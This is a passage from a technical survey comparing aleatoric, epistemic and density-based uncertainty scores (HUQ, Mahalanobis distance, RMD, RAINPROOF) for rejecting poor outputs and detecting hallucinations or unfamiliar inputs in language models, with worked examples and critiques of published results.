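With $c=1$, the same formula has the opposite effect. The reduction leaves only 10% of the doubly uncertain text's squared ranks, so its score falls to 810, barely above that of the clear and familiar text. When both ranks equal $r$, the score is $r^2(1 - r/cN)$, which rises only until $r$ reaches two thirds of $cN$. With $c=1$ and 100 reference cases, the score falls after rank 67, so texts beyond that point get lower scores as they become more uncertain on both counts. Setting $c$ to at least 1.5 prevents this.

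Even with a larger $c$, the score can fall as uncertainty rises. With $c=3$ and the aleatoric rank fixed at 96, raising the epistemic rank from 1 to 23 lowers the score from 4593 to 4435, because the aleatoric term shrinks by more than the epistemic term grows. The effect is small, but anyone who uses HUQ-2 should check the chosen $c$ on cases where both ranks are high, since AUC-RC may not reveal a problem there if the validation set contains few such cases.

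The medical study tested HUQ-2 on several text-based prediction tasks, including predicting whether hospital patients would die, classifying outpatient visits, and detecting depression and anxiety. The study presents HUQ-2 as state-of-the-art, but its results are mixed. The original HUQ did better than HUQ-2 on the outpatient visits (OV) and on two of the mental-health datasets, DE and AC. On two others, AL and AD, MD alone scored best, so adding an aleatoric score brought no benefit there.

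The mental-health results are weak evidence in either direction. The datasets are small, and results vary between runs by more than most of the gaps between methods, so a different set of runs could easily change which method comes first.

In predicting deaths, Monte Carlo dropout outperformed HUQ-2 over the first half of the rejection curve, which matters most to a hospital whose doctors can review only a minority of cases. However, dropout requires many runs of the network for each patient, while HUQ-2 needs only one. The mortality results for entropy and another baseline, delta, appear to have reversed signs, so HUQ-2's advantage over those two scores is weak evidence that it works better.

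## Why aleatoric scores can beat total uncertainty when a threshold is set

Kang and colleagues define total uncertainty as the expected loss of a prediction. If a system could compute this exactly, no other score would do better on average, because rejecting the outputs with the highest expected loss leaves those with the lowest. But real systems can only estimate it. A hybrid score is meant to get closer to the total by combining an aleatoric and an epistemic estimate, but it does worse than the aleatoric estimate alone when the epistemic estimate adds more noise than information.

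### A threshold needs only a good ordering

A score works with a threshold as long as wrong answers score higher than right ones, even if it measures uncertainty inaccurately or leaves out some kinds of it. An epistemic score therefore helps only if it tends to be higher for errors than for correct answers among the outputs the system handles.

On familiar inputs this tendency may be very weak. Their hidden representations all lie close to the training clusters, and the small differences in distance may come from topic or length rather than from anything that makes the model wrong. Ranking makes this worse because it gives trivial differences as much weight as important ones. HUQ ignores the epistemic rank of inputs it classes as in-distribution, but that group is narrow and excludes most familiar inputs.

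In the following example, a system has to reject three of eight answers, and the wrong answers are F, G and H. We use the sum of the two ranks as a proxy for total uncertainty.

| Answer | Correct? | Aleatoric rank | Epistemic rank | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | Yes | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| C | Yes | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| D | Yes | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| E | Yes | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| F | No | 6 | 1 | 7 |
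| G | No | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| H | No | 8 | 4 | 12 |

Using the aleatoric score, the system rejects F, G and H, so every remaining answer is right. If it uses the sum instead, it rejects D, G and H. It then discards the right answer D and keeps the wrong answer F, whose low epistemic rank offsets its fairly high aleatoric rank. Using the sum, the system would have to reject at least six answers to remove F.

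The sum does better if one of the errors is a confident answer to an unfamiliar question. In the next example, A, G and H are wrong.

| Answer | Correct? | Aleatoric rank | Epistemic rank | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| B | Yes | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| C | Yes | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| D | Yes | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| E | Yes | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| F | Yes | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| G | No | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| H | No | 8 | 7 | 15 |

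Now the aleatoric score rejects F, G and H and keeps A. The sum rejects A, G and H, because A has the highest epistemic rank. In both examples the two scores agree on the first two rejections, G and H. An operator with time to review only two answers would see no difference between the scores, so which score is better can depend on the threshold.

A simple model shows how informative the epistemic score has to be. Suppose each score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 among right answers and another with the same spread among wrong ones. The average for wrong answers is higher by $d_A$ on the aleatoric score and by $d_E$ on the epistemic score. If the two scores are otherwise independent, their sum separates right from wrong answers by

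$$d_{\text{sum}} = \frac{d_A + d_E}{\sqrt{2}}$$

standard deviations. The sum therefore beats the aleatoric score only if $d_E$ is more than $\sqrt{2}-1$, or about 41%, of $d_A$. With $d_A = 1.5$, the aleatoric score alone has a ROC-AUC of 0.86. Adding an uninformative epistemic score lowers it to 0.77, and adding an equally informative one raises it to 0.93.

This applies to an unweighted sum. With the best weights, a mixture never does worse than the aleatoric score in this model, since a useless score would get a weight of zero. In practice, those weights are hard to find from a limited set of validation examples.

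### Softmax response against density-based scores

Both situations occur in the 2023 HUQ experiments. The table shows the AUC-RC that Vazhentsev and colleagues measured for SR and for each density-based score used alone. Lower is better, and values are comparable only within a row.

| Dataset and network | SR | MD | DDU | RDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, ELECTRA | 3529 | 4693 | 4711 | 5759 |
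| Amazon, BERT | 4050 | 5097 | 4819 | 6299 |
| Twitter, ELECTRA | 887 | 913 | 915 | 1066 |
| Twitter, BERT | 897 | 933 | 926 | 1034 |
| ParaDetox, ELECTRA | 27.2 | 11.8 | 15.3 | 9.0 |
| ParaDetox, BERT | 21.8 | 10.4 | 13.0 | 8.6 |

On Amazon, SR beats every density-based score by a wide margin. With ELECTRA, MD's AUC-RC is 33% higher than SR's and RDE's is 63% higher, where lower is better. Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest that most mistakes there come from ambiguity rather than from unfamiliar texts. This fits the task, because the classifier has to infer a reviewer's grade from the text, and the five grades overlap in the paper's plots. A review halfway between two grades can be typical of the training data, so its distance from that data doesn't indicate that the classifier may be wrong.

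SR also has the lowest values on Twitter, where the test set consists of disputed tweets, but only RDE is clearly worse. The values for MD and DDU are 3% or 4% higher, which is about as much as the results vary between training runs.

ParaDetox shows the opposite pattern. With ELECTRA, RDE's AUC-RC is a third of SR's, and MD and DDU also do much better than SR. Accuracy on this dataset is very high, so perhaps few texts are ambiguous and the model makes many of its errors with high confidence, like answer A in the second example.

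Across all eight datasets, SR had the lower average in 26 of the 48 comparisons with a density-based score, so neither kind is the safer choice in general. The better choice can also depend on the model, even within one dataset. On Jigsaw, RDE was 17% better than SR with ELECTRA but slightly worse with BERT.

The evidence that SR can beat a combination of both kinds of uncertainty is weaker, because HUQ can reduce the weight of a poor input. For Amazon, the paper's ELECTRA chart shows a selected $\alpha$ of 0.9, which gives the aleatoric rank nine times the weight of the epistemic one. All versions of HUQ were within 1% of SR on that dataset. SR beat HUQ in a few comparisons, such as Twitter with ELECTRA and RDE (887 against 905), but never by more than the variation between runs. On Twitter, HUQ may have given distance too much weight because its validation examples came from the ordinary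 training tweets, while the test set contained the disputed ones.

### Whether a shift in the data explains HUQ's failures

To investigate why HUQ brought little improvement on some datasets, Vazhentsev and colleagues trained a logistic regression to distinguish training texts from test texts using ELECTRA's hidden representations. They took a high F1 score, which combines precision and recall, as a sign of a large shift between the two sets. The table compares these F1 scores with the gains they report for HUQ with DDU, and shows which of HUQ's two inputs did better alone.

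| Dataset | F1, training against test | HUQ's gain | Better input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.75 | 0.3% | SR |
| Jigsaw | 0.69 | 1.8% | SR |
| ImplicitHate | 0.66 | 0.02% | SR |
| Twitter | 0.35 | 1.9% | SR |
| 20 News Groups | 0.08 | 7.2% | DDU |
| ParaDetox | 0.02 | 4.6% | DDU |
| ToxiGen | 0.00 | 11.0% | SR |
| SST-5 | 0.00 | 3.9% | SR |

HUQ's gains tend to be smaller where the F1 score is higher. The paper reports the rank correlation as 0.8, but the values in its table give −0.80, and its text also describes a negative relationship.

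The paper's explanation is that after a large shift, most errors occur on OOD texts, which the epistemic score already catches. If so, DDU should beat SR on the datasets at the top of the table, but it loses on the first four. Its AUC-RC is 33% higher than SR's on Amazon and 52% higher on Jigsaw. DDU wins only on 20 News Groups and ParaDetox, where the logistic regression could hardly tell the two sets apart. The explanation also conflicts with the paper's earlier suggestion that most errors on Amazon come from ambiguity.

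The F1 scores also may not measure shift, because F1 depends heavily on the relative sizes of the training and test sets. The experiments used about 20,700 Amazon texts for training and 29,600 for testing. If the logistic regression saw them in those proportions, with test texts as the positive class, it could reach an F1 of 0.74 by labelling every text "test", close to the reported 0.75. On ToxiGen and SST-5, only about a tenth of the texts are test texts, so a model that labels every text "training" is right about 90% of the time but has an F1 of 0. ROC-AUC would be a better measure of shift because it doesn't depend on the sizes of the sets.

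A simpler explanation for the weak density-based scores is that a classifier can label unfamiliar texts correctly. If a whole test set differs from the training data but the classifier still labels much of it correctly, distances are high for both right and wrong answers and do little to separate them. The paper's plots show regions of the Twitter and ImplicitHate test sets that the training data do not cover, and SR did better than DDU on both.

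### Finding errors and finding unfamiliar inputs

The difference between the two tasks is especially clear in text generation. Malinin and Gales trained ensembles of ten networks for translation from English and six for speech recognition. They used total and epistemic uncertainty to find both poor outputs and OOD inputs. The table shows the best result for each kind of score.

| Task | Measure | Total uncertainty | Epistemic uncertainty |
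|---|---|---|---|
| Poor English–German translations | PRR | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Poor English–French translations | PRR | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Poor transcripts of clearly read speech | PRR | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| English input with its words scrambled | ROC-AUC | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| French input instead of English | ROC-AUC | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| German input instead of English | ROC-AUC | 0.41 | 0.89 |

Total uncertainty is better than epistemic uncertainty at finding poor outputs, but worse at finding unusual inputs to a translation system. When given French or German input, the English–German networks tended to copy the sentence with high confidence instead of translating it. Total uncertainty was therefore lower for these inputs than for ordinary English, which explains the ROC-AUC values below 0.5. An unusual input does not always lead to a wrong output, since a copied French sentence is a failed translation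 into German, but a copied German sentence is already in the right language.

The total-uncertainty score that best detected poor translations is the negative log-probability of the output, averaged over its tokens. Malinin and Gales classify it as total uncertainty because the probabilities come from an ensemble. Applied to a single model, the same formula gives log-perplexity, which belongs with the scores that the hybrid literature calls aleatoric. The choice of formula mattered as much as the kind of uncertainty, since mean token entropy from the same ensemble reached a PRR of only 0.28 on English–German, slightly below the best epistemic score. Malinin and Gales explain that entropy also counts tokens the model did not choose, while the log-probability depends only on the tokens in its translation.

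### The dispute over whether hallucination is epistemic

A photograph can have several acceptable captions because the task is ambiguous, but that ambiguity can't explain why a model mentions a table that isn't in the photograph. Epistemic scores are therefore plausibly better at detecting hallucinations than at detecting errors in general.

Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, trained five networks for each of four kinds of captioning model and used them to split the entropy of each predicted word into aleatoric and epistemic parts. The correlation with hallucination ranged from 0.27 to 0.36 for the epistemic part and from 0.13 to 0.30 for the aleatoric part. The epistemic correlation was higher for all four models, but for one the difference was only 0.313 to 0.299. The highest of these correlations accounts for only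 13% of the variation.

Xiao and Wang then used uncertainty to guide text generation. They changed beam search, which keeps the most promising partial texts at each step, by subtracting a multiple of the uncertainty from each candidate's log-probability. Without this penalty, one of the models had a hallucination rate of 5.5%. The heaviest epistemic penalty lowered the rate to 3.6% and made 4.6% of the captions generic. The heaviest aleatoric penalty lowered it only to 4.1%, and 28.4% of the captions became generic statements such as "there is no image here to provide a caption for".

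This advantage may not carry over to thresholds. A penalty changes what the model writes, and bland text is an easy way to reduce aleatoric uncertainty. A threshold is only used to decide whether to show the text. The correlations are more relevant to that decision, although Xiao and Wang calculated them for individual words rather than whole captions.

Xiao and Wang also studied sentences that describe tables from Wikipedia. Annotators judged 99% of the sentences with the lowest average uncertainty to be faithful to the table, compared with 41% of those with the highest. A moderate epistemic penalty raised faithfulness from 79% to 84%, but doubling the penalty lowered it to 80%, and only 73% of the sentences were then fluent, compared with 92% without a penalty. With 100 sentences per setting, the changes in faithfulness could easily be chance. They tried only the epistemic penalty on this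 task, so there is no comparison with an aleatoric one.

Epistemic scores have a clearer advantage on questions with several right answers. Asked to name a city on the Danube, a well-informed model might give Vienna, Budapest and Belgrade a probability of 0.3 each. Each would have an MSP score of 0.7, even though all three are correct. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues address this problem in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (2024) by prompting the model again with its own earlier responses to estimate epistemic uncertainty, as Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano explain in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026). The idea is that a model that knows several cities on the Danube should give much the same answers after seeing "Vienna" in the prompt, while a model that is guessing is more likely to repeat it.

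Two papers from 2026 claim that hallucination is generally an epistemic failure. Van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, argues that hallucinations typically arise from a lack of reliable knowledge rather than from ambiguous prompts. Fonseca and colleagues argue that an output is likely to be a hallucination if epistemic uncertainty is high and the model still gives an answer that looks confident. Both papers use detectors trained on signals from inside the network. On the question set HotpotQA, van Dijk's detector reached a ROC-AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.55 for perplexity.

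These results show that internal signals can predict errors, but not that the signals measure epistemic uncertainty. The detectors learned from labelled answers, so they could use any feature that correlates with mistakes. Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that language models have no usable posterior distribution over their parameters and treat their signals as proxies. They also point out that a model can repeat a falsehood from its training data. Both kinds of score may then be low, in which case no combination of them would catch the error.

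The main weakness in the argument for choosing a score based on the cause of hallucination is that missing knowledge can raise MSP too. Even if every hallucination came from missing knowledge, a score labeled "epistemic" would not necessarily detect hallucinations best.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, accept that epistemic uncertainty is particularly important for hallucination. But they argue that it is hard to find within a single response, because aleatoric variation may hide it. They split the variance of the hidden state $h_t$ at step $t$ into two parts:

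$$\mathrm{Var}(h_t) = \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\mathrm{Var}(h_t \mid w)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_{w}\big(\mathbb{E}[h_t \mid w]\big)$$

The first term on the right is aleatoric and comes from the random choice of tokens with the parameters $w$ held fixed. Each choice changes the next hidden state, and the differences can build up as the text continues, which gives this term a lower bound. The second term is epistemic and comes from uncertainty about the parameters. Its upper bound depends on how sensitive the hidden state is to the parameters and how much they could plausibly vary. Wang and colleagues conclude that the first term may be much larger than the second if training has narrowed the parameters down tightly.

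The conclusion holds only under demanding conditions. Tiny variances can add up over billions of parameters, and sensitivity to the parameters may also grow with the length of the text, so the lower bound on the first term need not exceed the upper bound on the second. The first term also disappears if the system always chooses the most probable token. The relative size of the two terms doesn't determine which is more useful for a threshold, because a large variance can't separate right answers from wrong ones if it is the same for both.

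Wang and colleagues arrived at this argument through an experiment that measured how widely hidden states spread in different directions. The measure reached a ROC-AUC of only about 0.57 within single responses from Llama-2-7b-chat. The same kind of measure averaged 0.76 when applied to ten sampled responses per question. This fits the idea that noise hides the epistemic signal, but van Dijk's trained detector also needs only one response, so Wang and colleagues may have chosen a measure that misses the useful information.

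*To Predict or Not to Predict?* compares the two kinds of score more directly, on a noisy classification task. Khallaf and Sharoff trained a multilingual version of BERT to distinguish simple sentences from complex ones. One test set labels text from Vikidia, an encyclopaedia for children, as simple and text from Wikipedia as complex, so an easy sentence from Wikipedia counts as complex. SR did well on nearly all measures. The dropout-averaged version of SR, which reflects total uncertainty, was clearly better only on the F1 score after rejecting the least certain 5%, but that measure is the closest to how a system with a threshold would use the score. Softmax-based scores became less reliable with a new kind of text or with little data for a language, while dropout scores were affected less.

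### Whether the two kinds can be separated

Choosing between aleatoric and epistemic scores makes sense only if they measure different things. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, show that researchers do not agree on how to define them. Suppose a model has learned that a coin has either two heads or two tails but not which. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between plausible models, it is at its maximum, because the two possibilities predict opposite results. If it means the number of models that remain plausible, it is close to zero, because only two are left. If it means distance from the training data, it depends on how many similar coins that data contains.

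Researchers also disagree about what counts as aleatoric uncertainty. When someone fits a straight line to curved data, some error remains however much data they collect. Some researchers call that error aleatoric because no straight line can remove it, while others do not, because a more flexible model could.

Estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also tend to rise and fall together. Kirchhof and colleagues cite image classification experiments in which Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) found rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. Both kinds of estimate were about equally good at detecting out-of-distribution images and at predicting disagreement between human annotators. Many of these methods derive both estimates from the same set of predictions, which could explain some of the correlation. But *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger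 Forecasting* (2025) used a distinct method for each and still found a rank correlation of 0.91 for one of its models.

Such correlations make combining the scores less useful. In the simple model from the start of this section, if the scores have a correlation of $\rho$ among right answers and among wrong ones, the divisor changes from $\sqrt{2}$ to $\sqrt{2+2\rho}$. With $\rho = 0.8$, the sum beats the aleatoric score only if the epistemic score separates right from wrong answers at least 90% as well as the aleatoric score does. If both are equally good, combining them improves the separation by 5%, compared with 41% for independent scores. HUQ may be less affected, since Vazhentsev and colleagues show several ParaDetox sentences for which MD and SR disagree strongly.

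Aleatoric and epistemic scores can have a low correlation, but that doesn't prove that a method has separated the two kinds of uncertainty. *HybridFlow* (2025) reports correlations of about 0.15 on a regression dataset. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) argues that a low correlation is necessary for separation but not sufficient. For example, the output of a random number generator would have no correlation with an aleatoric score, but it wouldn't measure epistemic uncertainty.

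Some researchers are trying to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in language models, while others want to replace the distinction. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (2026) reports success in separating them when a model learns a task from examples in its prompt, and applies the result to hallucination detection. The method uses function vectors, which represent the task inside the network, as an indirect substitute for sampling from a posterior over possible tasks. Researchers have to tune the method for each model.

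Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, instead divide uncertainty into ambiguity in the prompt, gaps in the model's knowledge and randomness in the choice of tokens. They find that the largest component can change with the model's size and the task. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) criticises the two-way split as too crude for language models and calls for a finer classification by source. Kirchhof and colleagues add that the boundary between the two types moves during a conversation. If a user asks when "the botanist" died, the ambiguity seems irreducible until the model asks which botanist the user means.

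### When each score should win

An aleatoric score should do best when the inputs resemble the training data, each has one right answer, and most errors come from choosing between close alternatives. Amazon reviews nearly meet these conditions, except that people can disagree about which graded label is right. An aleatoric score should also do best when the epistemic estimate is poor, for instance with too few reference examples to estimate a covariance matrix reliably.

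An epistemic score should do best when the model makes confident mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, or when a wide spread of probabilities is harmless because many answers would be right. The second situation is common in open-ended writing, where MSP can be almost useless, as it was for XSum summaries. Even then, a density-based score is useful only if distance rises with the chance of error, and there is no reason to expect that for a list of Danube cities.

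A combination of aleatoric and epistemic scores should do best when each catches errors that the other misses. Choosing the weights also requires validation examples with about the same mix of ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs as the system will receive in use. If unfamiliar inputs are rare in validation but common in use, the epistemic score will get too little weight.

Operators rarely know in advance which of these situations applies. They can find out by grading a sample of real outputs and comparing the scores at the rejection rate they can tolerate, but the sample has to contain enough errors. If a model is wrong 3% of the time, 300 graded outputs will include only about nine errors, and catching one more or one fewer could change which score looks best.

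## Measuring how far generated text lies from familiar data

A density-based score for a classifier measures how far a text lies from the nearest class of training texts. Text generators have no comparable classes. They choose among tokens at each step, but a cluster for every token would be impractical because a vocabulary is about a hundred times larger than the usual set of classes, as Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) point out in *RAINPROOF*. There is no obvious alternative grouping. Generators also produce a hidden representation for every token they write, so a score for the whole answer has to combine many representations into one number.

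### One cluster instead of many

The simplest solution averages the representations of all tokens in a text and treats the training data as a single Gaussian cluster. With $h_i$ as the representation of token $i$ of $N$, the Mahalanobis distance (MD) becomes

$$U^{\mathrm{MD}}(x) = (\bar h-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\bar h-\mu), \qquad \bar h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ now describe all the training texts together. The minimum over classes disappears.

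This simplification can make unfamiliar text look familiar. In the earlier example of neutral and toxic posts, the two classes centred on (0, 0) and (10, 0), with a horizontal variance of 4 and a vertical variance of 1. A single Gaussian for equal numbers of both has its centre at (5, 0) and a horizontal variance of 29, because it also has to cover the gap between the classes. The borderline post at (5, 0) now gets a distance of 0, while a typical neutral post at (0, 0) gets 0.86, so the method treats the nearly empty region between the classes as the most familiar. The single Gaussian still detects texts far outside both classes, such as a post at (0, 8), which has a distance of about 65, but it misses texts in the gap between them. Darrin and colleagues found that the hidden states of text generators do not form the single cluster that the method assumes.

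### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

In *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models*, Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues (2023) tested the single-Gaussian version on three networks: mBART for translation from English into German or Russian, BART for summaries and T5 for factual questions. All three have an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. They computed one distance using the encoder's last layer, averaged over the input tokens, and another using the decoder's last layer, averaged over the output tokens.

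Vazhentsev and colleagues created OOD inputs by shuffling the words of ordinary inputs or taking texts from another domain or language. The translation models, for example, received French sentences, audiobook transcripts and Reddit comments. The table gives the ROC-AUC for separating OOD inputs from ordinary ones. It compares the encoder's MD with an ensemble's total uncertainty, measured on whole sequences, and with the best of fourteen ensemble scores in each row.

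| Model's task | OOD input | MD, encoder | Ensemble, total uncertainty | Best ensemble score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | Shuffled words | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| English–German translation | French | 0.92 | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| English–German translation | Audiobook transcripts | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| English–German translation | Reddit comments | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| English–Russian translation | Shuffled words | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
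| English–Russian translation | French | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| English–Russian translation | Audiobook transcripts | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| English–Russian translation | Reddit comments | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Summaries of film reviews | News articles | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| English factual questions | Russian questions | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.80 |

Several ensemble scores are far below 0.5, the level of chance. Seven of the fourteen fell below chance for French input to the English–German model, and thirteen did for news articles given to the film-review model. The English–German model tended to copy French sentences with high confidence, as Malinin and Gales's networks had.

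T5 failed differently. It answered "Bucharest" when asked in English for the capital of Romania, but when asked in Russian, it produced fragments of Russian words and gave them a higher average probability than it had given the right answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ensemble's total uncertainty fell from 0.67 for the English question to 0.20 for the Russian one, while the encoder's MD rose from 0.02 to 0.94. Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest that the network responds to such unfamiliar input with a default pattern based on token frequency.

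The encoder's MD never scored below chance in these experiments, and it scored between 0.87 and 1.00 in all the summarisation and question-answering settings. In one translation experiment, it added only about 18% to the running time of a single model, while the ensemble took more than eleven times as long as that model.

The results for English–Russian translation are weaker than the paper's main text suggests. It describes MD as outperforming every ensemble method on audiobook transcripts for both translation models, but the appendix lists 0.86 for MD on the English–Russian model and 0.97 for the best ensemble method. On that model, MD won only on shuffled words. Comparing MD with the best of fourteen ensemble scores favors the ensembles, since nobody could choose the best one in advance, but one of those scores, total uncertainty, beat MD by itself in the other three settings.

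Some of the OOD inputs were also easy to recognise. The sample transcripts in the paper are entirely in capital letters, so a rule that counts capitals might detect them just as well. A language identifier would detect the Russian questions. Reddit comments are closer to what a deployed English translation system would receive, and on these the encoder's MD reached only 0.75 and 0.72.

The averaging method also mattered. For the Russian model and audiobook transcripts, replacing the average over tokens with the maximum lowered the encoder's ROC-AUC from 0.86 to 0.63. Taking that maximum after averaging all the layers lowered it to 0.13. The decoder's MD usually performed worse than the encoder's, and for French input to the Russian model its ROC-AUC was only 0.47. The plain average of the encoder's last layer was the most stable choice, but most current large language models have only a decoder,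 so they can't use it.

### Relative distance

Plain MD treats every kind of deviation from the training data alike, including those that are common in text generally. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, therefore subtract a second distance:

$$\mathrm{RMD}(x) = \mathrm{MD}(x) - \mathrm{MD}_0(x)$$

$\mathrm{MD}_0$ is the distance to a background Gaussian fitted on a large, varied collection of web text. A high relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) means a text is much further from the training data than from ordinary web text.

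For example, suppose the training data and the background share the centre (0, 0). The training data have a variance of 1 in both directions, while the background has a variance of 1 horizontally and 25 vertically. Texts at (5, 0) and (0, 5) both have an MD of 25. Their background distances are 25 and 1, so their RMDs are 0 and 24. Only the second text deviates in a direction where the training data differ from the background. The first is equally far from both, so RMD gives it the same score as a text at the centre, which could be a disadvantage if the text is gibberish.

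Ren and colleagues tested RMD on the inputs and outputs of a model that summarises BBC news and an English–French translation model. For outputs, the reference was the human-written summaries or translations in the training data, and the background was the model's own outputs for web text. The output score can therefore also reflect signs of poor machine writing.

RMD was especially helpful when the OOD texts resembled the training data. The input MD distinguished CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC articles with a ROC-AUC of 0.65, and the input RMD reached 0.83. The output MD and RMD reached 0.94 and 0.96. Perplexity reached 0.42, so the model was on average more confident about the unfamiliar articles. In some of these cases, it summarised the article as "All images are copyrighted". For translations of Reddit comments, the input MD reached 0.67 and the input RMD 0.94.

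### Unfamiliar inputs and bad outputs

Generators, like classifiers, can handle unfamiliar inputs well, so a good OOD detector may still be poor at selective generation. Ren and colleagues' translation results show how much a detector's performance can differ between the two tasks. BLEURT, a neural measure of translation quality, runs from 0 to 1 here, and higher scores are better.

| Test set | Average BLEURT | ROC-AUC of input RMD |
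|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training domain | 0.67 | n/a |
| Legal texts | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| News test set from 2014 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Medical texts | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Koran | 0.49 | 0.96 |

RMD was good at distinguishing the 2014 news sentences from the training domain, but the model translated them better than its own held-out data. Rejecting them as unfamiliar would have lowered the average quality of the remaining translations. Rejecting the Koran sentences, however, makes sense. The legal texts count as OOD because they come from another collection, but they share many words with the training data, and the model translated them best of all. RMD's ROC-AUC of 0.39 on the legal texts means it failed to detect them as OOD, but this would help in selective generation.

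Differences between test sets can also make a distance look better at predicting quality than it is. Ren and colleagues asked people to rate 100 summaries from each of four datasets and compared the ratings with the uncertainty scores using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. In the table, a positive value means that higher uncertainty went with lower ratings. The last column is for the sum of the percentile ranks of perplexity and RMD.

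| Summarised texts | Perplexity | Output RMD | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC news (familiar) | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Reddit stories | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| All four together | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

On familiar BBC articles, RMD was almost unrelated to summary quality. Its correlation of 0.39 on the combined data arises partly because RMD differs between datasets and people rated the BBC summaries highest on average and the chat summaries lowest. Within the chat dialogues, RMD also outperformed perplexity, so it carries some information about individual outputs when the input is far from the training data. With 100 summaries per dataset, chance alone typically shifts these correlations by about 0.07, so the smaller differences are unreliable.

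In translation, the benefit within datasets was even weaker. Input RMD had a correlation of 0.15 with quality on familiar data and −0.07 on the Koran, compared with 0.31 and 0.22 for perplexity. Adding the two scores' ranks still raised the correlation on the combined data to 0.36, from 0.29 for perplexity alone. This sum preceded HUQ and has the same purpose, but it has no thresholds and weights both ranks equally.

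In their benchmark, Darrin and colleagues measured both how well a detector finds OOD inputs and how well the system performs on the inputs that remain. The benchmark includes new domains, such as medical texts, and closely related languages, such as Afrikaans for a model trained on Dutch. They found that detectors could discard inputs the model handled well and keep others it handled badly, which lowered the system's overall performance.

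Their own detector, RAINPROOF, needs no hidden states. It averages the model's next-token probability distributions over an output and compares the result with the averages for a set of familiar examples:

$$a(x) = \min_{p \in S}\, D\big(p \,\|\, \bar p(x)\big)$$

Here $\bar p(x)$ is the averaged distribution for the new output, $S$ contains the averaged distributions for the familiar examples, and $D$ measures how different two distributions are. The score is high when even the most similar familiar example differs greatly from the new output. When there are no familiar examples, a simpler version compares each next-token distribution with one that gives all tokens equal probability.

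Darrin and colleagues report that RAINPROOF removed most OOD samples and improved performance on the task itself. In a later comparison, Vashurin and colleagues tested its simpler version with two measures of the difference between distributions. It did poorly, with a PRR between −0.54 and 0.23 depending on the measure and output length. The comparison used ordinary test sets rather than OOD inputs, so it doesn't contradict the original result, but it shows that the benefit may disappear when the inputs are familiar.

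### Density scores in the LM-Polygraph benchmark

Vashurin and colleagues tested uncertainty scores for selective generation with larger language models on seven datasets, which cover conversational questions, trivia, multiple-choice exams, school mathematics, news summaries and translation from French and German. They used Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B and ranked the scores by PRR. They limited most test sets to 2,000 examples and reserved 1,000 training examples per dataset for methods that need reference data. Another part of their benchmark tests the scores on individual claims in biographies.

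Grading by word overlap can give a high score to an answer that differs from the reference only by the word "not". For most datasets, the benchmark instead uses neural measures such as AlignScore, which assesses whether one text supports another. It grades mathematics and multiple-choice answers by accuracy.

Density-based scores did badly on most tasks. The table shows their prediction rejection ratio (PRR), with AlignScore as the measure of output quality, for outputs of different lengths from both models and all datasets. All the distances use averaged token representations from the decoder. Robust density estimation (RDE), the robust variant of Mahalanobis distance (MD), compresses these representations first.

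| Output length in characters | MSP | MD | RMD | RDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.12 | −0.10 | −0.06 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | −0.11 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | −0.48 | −0.05 | 0.16 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | −0.14 | 0.14 | −0.11 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | −0.23 | 0.12 | −0.22 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | −0.18 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | −0.14 | −0.14 | 0.09 |

MD did worse than random rejection in six of the seven groups, and neither RMD nor RDE ever exceeded 0.16. MSP, which requires no reference data, did better at every length. Some of the negative values may come from pooling the datasets, because a distance of 500 may mean different things for different reference sets. But the separate results for each dataset were also mostly poor.

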